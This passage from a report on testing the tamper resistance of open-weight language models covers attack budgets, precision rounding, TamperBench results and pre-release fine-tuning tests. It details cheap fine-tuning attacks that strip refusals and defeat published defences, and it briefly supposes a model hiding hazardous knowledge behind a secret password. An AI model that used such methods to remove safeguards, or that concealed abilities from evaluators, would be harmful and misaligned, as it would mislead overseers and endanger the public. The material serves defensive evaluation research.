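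An evaluator can't compute the most an attacker could recover within a given budget, because nobody can run every attack that fits the budget. The attacks the evaluator does run must also be strong enough for their failure to be evidence that an edit is robust. Proud and Fram didn't run recovery attacks on one of their editing methods because the same attacks had restored less than half of what an ordinary RMU edit had removed.

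### Numerical precision

Developers usually train in a 32-bit number format and release in a 16-bit one called bf16, which stores each weight to only two or three significant digits. Rounding to bf16 removes any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. Near 0.0123, for example, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 is lost. With a common training algorithm, ten updates at a learning rate of one millionth move a weight by roughly 0.00001, which is too little to survive rounding at that value, but ten updates at ten times that rate move it far enough.

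An evaluator who tests the 32-bit training copy may therefore be testing a stronger edit than the one the developer releases. In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, the likelihood of correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the training copies as in the saved 16-bit copies.

Rounding can also weaken an attack, as it did with the gentlest attack on the Perl model. But an attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model can avoid rounding by keeping the result in 32 bits, if they have the memory, so it seems safer to test the attacked model in both formats and report the higher score.

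Evaluators need to run the model to measure an edit's effect, because the number of changed weights can be misleading. When Proud and Fram merged eight LoRA corrections into 16-bit weights, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes, but the number of harmful requests the models answered changed by no more than eight out of 200.

### Units for the budget

Casper and colleagues list tokens, updates, computation and effort among the ways to measure an attack, though each leaves something out. They say the lack of a standard measure makes tests harder to compare.

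| Unit | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Attackers who are short of data | Their length and quality, and how often the attacker reuses them |
| Updates | Comparing runs with the same settings | The examples per update, the size of the model and the learning rate |
| Tokens | Comparing amounts of text | The size of the model and the quality of the text |
| Computation | Comparing an attack with training from scratch | The work of collecting data |
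| Money | Comparing attackers' means | Changes in prices, and often data and labour |
| Skill | Separating novices from specialists | Any agreed scale |

Updates are the most common unit and one of the easiest to misread. A rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,k\,T$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $k$ the number of tokens in each update and $T$ the number of updates. For a given model, 1,000 updates on long documents can easily take more computation than 10,000 on short questions.

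The long attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 updates, each of which used about 30,500 tokens and took roughly six seconds on two GPUs. At an assumed rental price of \$3 per GPU-hour, the whole attack costs about \$100, and 3,000 updates cost about \$30.

Training on short examples costs even less. Sixteen quiz questions of 60 tokens each make an update of about 1,000 tokens. If training time falls in proportion to the token count, 3,000 such updates take about ten minutes and cost around a dollar. The real figures would be somewhat higher because small updates use the hardware less efficiently, but an attacker may still be able to break a defence that "resists thousands of updates" within an hour.

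These prices cover one successful run, but an attacker who has to search for good settings also pays for the failed runs. Forty attempts at the full attack would cost about \$4,000. An evaluation should therefore report the cost of both the whole search and the successful run.

Stating the budget in money makes it easier to compare very different attackers. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, at about \$1,200. A hobbyist could afford that, but it covers only removing refusals from a model that already has the relevant ability. Teaching a model a subject it doesn't know could cost far more.

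Skill is the hardest part of the budget to measure, and one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Using one of these models takes no more skill than using the original.

### Curves of cost against success

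Suppose the pass mark is 500 updates. An edit that fails at 510 gets the same verdict as one that fails at 50,000, and a developer can choose a pass mark just below the point where the defence gives way. A better report would give the highest score that any tested attack reached at each budget:

$$S(B) = \max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big)$$

This curve never falls as $B$ grows, because an attacker with more money can still run the cheaper attack. Readers can find the budget they are worried about on the curve and see what an attacker could achieve with it.

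The number of passes an attacker makes through the harmful data can greatly affect how defences compare. BECON, the curvature-based defence, looked far safer than TAR after five passes but about equally weak after 100, so either comparison alone would be misleading.

Drawing the curve requires varying the settings at each budget. Proud and Fram attacked their Perl model with five learning rates and four amounts of data, from 8 to 512 examples, running each combination three times. At the highest learning rate, no amount of data gave measurable recovery in all three runs. An evaluator who used only that rate would have drawn a flat, reassuring curve, even though eight examples are enough for the model to recover at a lower rate.

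### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest standardised comparison so far, with nine attacks run on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It mainly tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so it provides less evidence about safety edits that remove knowledge, but its method of tuning attacks would work for either kind of edit.

Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth optimises the numbers that represent the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings on every model, a total of 320 training runs per model. The settings included the learning rate, the text format and the maximum number of updates, which ranged from 16 to 1,024. Hossain and colleagues then discarded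 any run that cut the model's score on a general exam by more than 10%, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

Without the limit on lost ability, the "best" full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's exam score from 59% to 18%.

Every model failed against its most effective attack, which raised harmfulness above 0.74 while keeping the model's general ability within the limit. The table gives the average harmfulness after each of the six malicious fine-tuning attacks.

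| Harmful fine-tuning attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Wording that sets the model's aims against each other | 0.84 |
| Plain examples, updating every weight | 0.82 |
| Plain examples, with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Wording that includes a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Examples translated into French | 0.76 |
| Wording that imposes a neutral style | 0.76 |

The first attack was the most harmful of the nine on 14 of the 21 models. Plain LoRA came within 0.03 of it on average, so an evaluator with little time would lose fairly little by starting with plain LoRA.

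The ranking of models is harder to interpret. Among the Qwen3 models, post-trained versions were usually less harmful after the attacks than base versions. The order was reversed for the Llama models. Very small models also scored lower on harmfulness, mainly because their answers were of lower quality. The smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one, so its lower score reflects limited capability rather than tamper resistance.

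Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences. Of these, only TAR clearly reduced the worst score, by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, against 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from TAR not following the requested answer format, but it still scored only 24% with a grader that allowed for this.

In another test, Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences against a weak attack of at most 64 updates, with only 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Every defended model in that test scored at least 0.82 against the full LoRA attack, so reporting only the first result would overstate the protection.

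The scores are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best of 40 noisy results and reported the same measurement they had used to pick it. But the scores may understate the damage an attacker with more data could do. In a separate test on one model, increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so there is no reason here to expect larger models to be safer.

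### Tests before release

OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model before publishing it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests and states the attacker's budget unusually clearly. The attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of GPU time, but can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

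The evaluation included two attacks. The first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. The second added training to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The biology training helped substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's biology tests, the attacked model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. The cybersecurity training made little difference. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model stayed below the company's "High" risk level in both fields, and the results contributed to the decision to release.

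The test measured how dangerous gpt-oss would be once someone had removed its safeguards, so the model passed even though its refusals had failed completely. Measuring this is sensible for a release decision, but a pass is no evidence of tamper resistance.

The test could also have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they hadn't tried adding back documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They also compared the attacked model with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous and so strengthens their conclusion that the release added little. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

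Few developers have publicly followed this example. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released by October 2025, along with several image and video generators, and found such tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on hazardous subjects. The altered models gave no more help than existing open-weight models. The post doesn't state how much data, how many updates or how much money the fine-tuning took, and it mentions no training to improve the models in those subjects, so readers can't tell how strong an attacker the evaluation covers.

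DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the company will test models intended for open release with the service's protective filters switched off, to approximate what outsiders receive. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) adds that models at least as capable as the best open-weight ones need approval from an internal committee. Switching off the filters matches what an attacker downloads, but it doesn't account for the attacker then fine-tuning the model, which neither article mentions.

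### Which attackers are worth planning for

Some researchers think resisting a well-funded attacker who can fine-tune the model is hopeless. The budgets in published tests are far smaller than what such an attacker could spend. People who want an unrestricted model might pool a million dollars, and a state might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. With 1% of the GPU time that O'Brien and colleagues spent training one model, an attacker could run their long attack for about 46,000 updates instead of 10,000. Small changes to an attack also help a lot. For example, new learning rates and random seeds defeated TAR and RepNoise.

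The pessimists also worry that a successful defence against fine-tuning would hinder evaluators, who fine-tune models to find knowledge that an edit has hidden. A model could then retain hazardous knowledge that a secret password unlocks and still pass the evaluators' tests.

People who value partial resistance, including Proud and Fram, mostly accept that nobody can stop an attacker who can afford to train a new model. But each increase in the cost of an attack rules out some people, and many potential misusers have little money or expertise. More expensive attacks might also be easier to detect. If governments could one day track very large training runs, a defence that forced attackers to use that much computation would expose them.

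Results so far suggest that the pessimists are right about well-funded attackers. How well a defence holds against weaker attackers depends largely on whether a stronger one shares the modified model. The thousands of unrestricted models on Hugging Face suggest that people readily share models without refusals, and if the first attacker spends \$100,000 to defeat a defence and then publishes the weights, later attackers get them for free. A government that recovers weapons knowledge, however, has good reason to keep it secret. Raising the cost of an attack therefore looks more promising for edits that remove rare, hazardous knowledge than for those that remove celebrity faces or protect general refusals.

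Proud and Fram argued in November 2026 that open-weight models had not yet reached the level at which removing capabilities from the weights becomes critical. This may already understate the risk in cybersecurity. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser bug in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, did so in 56.

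### Matching claims to tests

A good report states which attackers its tests leave out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that the robustness scores cover only attacks through prompts, and that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of those scores. The UK AI Security Institute notes that tests of inputs and outputs can't assess the risks of modifying an open-weight model.

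An evaluation can reasonably leave out weight changes when the attacker can't make them, or when the research question is what an edit left behind. Even for a model that stays on its owner's servers, fine-tuning a private copy gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover.

| Attacker's access | What a passed test supports | When the test can leave out weight changes |
|---|---|---|
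| Prompts only | The tested prompts did not recover the target within the stated number of attempts | When the owner keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning |
| Gradients with frozen weights | The tested searches found no input that recovers the target | When the attacker must use the input on someone else's hosted copy, or when the research question is what the edit left behind |
| A fine-tuning service | The target stayed suppressed under the training that the service's data checks and update limits allow | Never, because customers can change the weights |
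| Free modification of weights | No tested attack within the stated budget recovered the target, in the tested formats and precisions | Never, if the claim is about tamper resistance |
| Tampering before the edit | The tested triggers did not bring the target back after the edit | When the attacker can only send prompts to the finished model |
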